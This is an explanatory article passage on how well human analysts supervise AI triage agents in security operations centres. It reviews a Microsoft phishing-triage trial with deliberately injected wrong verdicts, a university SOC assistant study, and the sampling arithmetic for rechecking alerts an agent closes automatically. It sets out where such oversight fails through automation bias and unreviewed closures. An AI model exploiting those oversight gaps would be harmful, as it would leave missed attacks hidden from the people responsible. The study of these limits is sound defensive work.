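Companies often respond to worries about these agents by saying that people stay in charge. That helps only to the extent that people notice the agents' mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's answer instead of checking it oneself. In the cry-wolf effect, by contrast, people trust a tool too little. The same analyst can distrust a noisy detection rule and still believe an agent that calls the rule's alerts harmless.

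The best evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft researcher's trial of the company's own product. Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. A second saw the emails with those the agent had classified as malicious first, but didn't know that an agent was involved. A control group saw the emails in random order.

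The agent had been right about all 93 emails in the collection, so Bono had to invent mistakes. For ten malicious emails, he changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached the reason it had given for a harmless email of the same kind. A fake message from Microsoft 365, for example, got the agent's explanation for a real one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious". Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

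| What the agent concluded | Analysts' mistake | With the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Condemned the harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| Rightly "not malicious" | Condemned the harmless email | 14% | 35% |
| Rightly "malicious" | Missed the malicious email | 12% | 18% |

Seeing a wrong "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the email, from about 9 of 52 to about 26 of 56. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had little effect, and the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and Gao found a similar asymmetry when they gave models false notes about program code.

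The "not malicious" verdicts also helped analysts avoid mistaking harmless emails for attacks, which they did far less often than the control group. A rough signal detection calculation gives a d' of about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the analysts who saw the verdicts, so the two groups were about equally good at telling attacks from harmless emails. The analysts who saw "not malicious" needed stronger evidence to call an email an attack, with a criterion about 0.8 standard deviations stricter.

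Part of this shift was sensible. One email in five was malicious, but only one in twenty of those the agent had called harmless, so analysts should demand more evidence before calling one of those malicious. Bono also gave analysts four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email, and rewarded speed. On 20 emails that the agent called harmless, one of them malicious, the analysts who saw the verdicts would earn about 18.5 points on average. The control group would earn 15.7, and someone who accepted every verdict without reading the emails would earn 19. If catching an attack were worth 20 points, the control group would do best, with about 29 points against 27, and accepting everything would still earn only 19. So analysts in the trial responded to the agent's stated accuracy and to the points lost by missing an attack. The danger is that they would respond the same way to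 an agent whose stated accuracy came from agreement with other analysts.

### Closing without review

Microsoft's product automatically resolves emails that it classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that his results support this practice because analysts mostly agree with the agent's harmless verdicts. But 54% of analysts who saw a wrong harmless verdict still caught the malicious email, which they could not have done if it had been resolved automatically.

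Whether the agent and analysts together miss more malicious emails than the control group depends on how many the agent wrongly closes. Analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent correctly flagged, while the control group found 79% of all malicious emails. If the agent recognises 80% of malicious emails, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, the agent and analysts together catch 80% × 88%, or about 70%. The agent would have to recognise about 90% to match the control group.

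After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that the share of attacks caught was 4 points lower than with manual work, a difference that could be due to chance, and concludes that the gain in speed doesn't reduce protection. The data don't establish this. He had asked whether the share would stay within 3 points of manual work, and the trial was too imprecise to distinguish a 4-point loss from none.

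The gain in speed is large, though. Analysts who read only the emails the agent called malicious found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute, even when Bono assumed an imperfect agent and frequent attacks. With a perfect agent and the attack rate in his sample, they found 6.5 times as many. Most of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent called harmless, and about a fifth or less came from the agent's explanations. A team that has time for only half its reported emails might catch more attacks with the agent than without it, even though the agent closes some real attacks.

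An email also differs from most alerts because much of the evidence is in the message itself. An analyst who doubts a harmless verdict on the night script has to search logs or telephone somebody. Checking the agent's verdict therefore takes more work than it does for an email, and analysts may do less of it.

### Four months in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which the model could not close alerts. Two of the researchers worked as first-line analysts at the university for about 14 months and built an assistant called the Companion. It searches the SOC's logs and outside reputation services, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It runs on the SOC's own hardware and has read-only access to data. An analyst decides what to file and signs it.

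From the end of April to the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 real tickets, and three of them handled 100 of these. The analysts reused at least part of the draft's text in 98 tickets. The verdicts fared differently. The following counts come from the totals in the paper:

| The Companion's draft verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
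|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts moved 34 verdicts towards "harmless" and two towards "malicious". They deleted the recommended action in 34 tickets, only some of which also had their verdicts lowered. They never added an action the Companion had not proposed.

These analysts were willing to overrule the model, but almost always to close a ticket. They overturned none of the 38 drafts that classified an alert as harmless. All 38 may have been right, or the analysts may have accepted them without checking. The study doesn't show which, because nobody independently established what had caused each alert. The researchers say that they did not measure accuracy and that analysts chose which tickets to bring to the Companion.

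Many of the lowered verdicts were probably correct. Fifteen of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign came from one rule, which fires when a device connects to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. University students often set up such tunnels, and Banstola and colleagues say the Companion lacked this local knowledge. But an intruder on a student's laptop could use the same service, so knowing that students often use it isn't enough to tell whether a particular connection is harmless.

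In the researchers' view, six of the seven drafts that analysts changed from malicious to benign were judgement calls. Five of these depended on how far an address's clean reputation should count against a rule that had recognised an attack, and in four of those five the traffic had been dropped before it got in. The seventh draft was a plain error by the Companion, which found a mention of a malware sample in the rule's documentation and wrote as if the sample were on the machine. Analysts who correct errors of that kind have good reason to doubt the next draft that calls an alert malicious.

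In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty before filing. Anyone who later reads these tickets, or any model trained on them, gets a confident verdict even though the investigation ended in doubt.

The analysts also wanted proof before they would rely on the Companion. They used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks, when it described its search results in text. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each result, and use rose sharply. The screenshots let analysts quickly confirm that the model had not invented a result. But screenshots can't show whether the model ran the right search, since a screenshot of an empty result from the wrong server looks just as convincing.

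### Studies that leave the question open

Few other studies measure how supervision affects misses. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, report that misleading confidence scores cause many more missed attacks, but they tested this in a simulation without human analysts. The simulated analyst that sees ordinary confidence scores escalates an alert only when the score is at least 0.7, while the one that sees only a verdict escalates from 0.5. The higher threshold produces more misses by construction. They leave a study with human participants to future work.

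They recommend setting the threshold by the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, as in the earlier formula for the criterion. No one has tested whether analysts would follow such advice if an interface displayed it.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had people judge alerts with four kinds of explanation from an automated adviser. It counts a "decision reversal" whenever a participant changes an initial verdict after reading the explanation. That count alone doesn't measure automation bias, because it combines analysts whom the adviser corrected with analysts whom it misled. Separating the two requires known mistakes, such as the ones Bono invented.

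Ndichu and colleagues rated the evidence in 87 studies of automated alert screening and placed only a few in the category for tests in working SOCs.

### How many closures to check

An analyst who reviews only the alerts a model escalates can catch every wrong escalation but never sees the alerts it wrongly closed, and adding a second reviewer to that queue doesn't help. To find wrong closures, someone has to recheck closed alerts, and because wrong closures are rare, a random sample has to be large to include many of them.

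If a share p of closures is wrong, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p) to the power n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n has to be about 3/p. At the five minutes per alert that CrowdStrike assumes, the work grows quickly:

| Wrong closures | Closures to check for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 |
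| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 2,500 |

A reviewer who checks 20 closures a day would need about 150 days to reach the second row. By the same rule, if 300 checks find no wrong closures, the true share of wrong closures may still be as high as 1 in 100. For a model that closes 1,000 alerts a day, that would mean ten missed attacks a day.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong closure. If reviewers behaved like the analysts in Bono's trial, they would miss 46% of the mistakes when they saw the agent's verdict and 17% when they did not. In the second row, they would need about 5,500 checks with the verdict visible and 3,600 with it hidden. A team can get this improvement by hiding the verdict and the model's reasons until the reviewer has decided, and by mixing in some escalated alerts so that reviewers cannot assume the agent closed every alert they see.

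Reviewers also need to see the underlying evidence. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a model often omitted critical details or contained errors.

Analysts find more missed attacks by checking the riskiest closures first than by checking at random. Suppose a model closes 10,000 alerts in a month, of which ten are attacks, and six of those ten are among the 1,000 alerts it closed after its searches returned nothing. Checking 500 closures at random would find 0.5 attacks on average, while checking 400 of the 1,000 and 100 of the rest would find about 2.4. Results on ALERT-BENCH suggest that closures after empty searches are a reasonable place to start, since GPT-4.1 was wrong about twice as often when it closed an alert after finding nothing.

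A team that samples this way has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of mistakes. In this example, each mistake found in the risky group stands for 2.5 mistakes and each one found among the ordinary closures stands for 90, so a single mistake there would add 90 to the estimate. The team still needs the 100 ordinary checks, because without them it would not learn if its idea of "risky" was wrong.

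Sampling closed alerts also doesn't give the miss rate. If 10,000 closures include ten attacks, the model missed 10% of attacks if it escalated 90 others, but 83% if it escalated only two. Staging attacks measures the miss rate without thousands of reviews. If a team stages 60 different attacks and the model escalates them all, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 5%. But the team learns little about attacks it didn't think to stage, and it can find the ones the model missed only by reviewing closed alerts.
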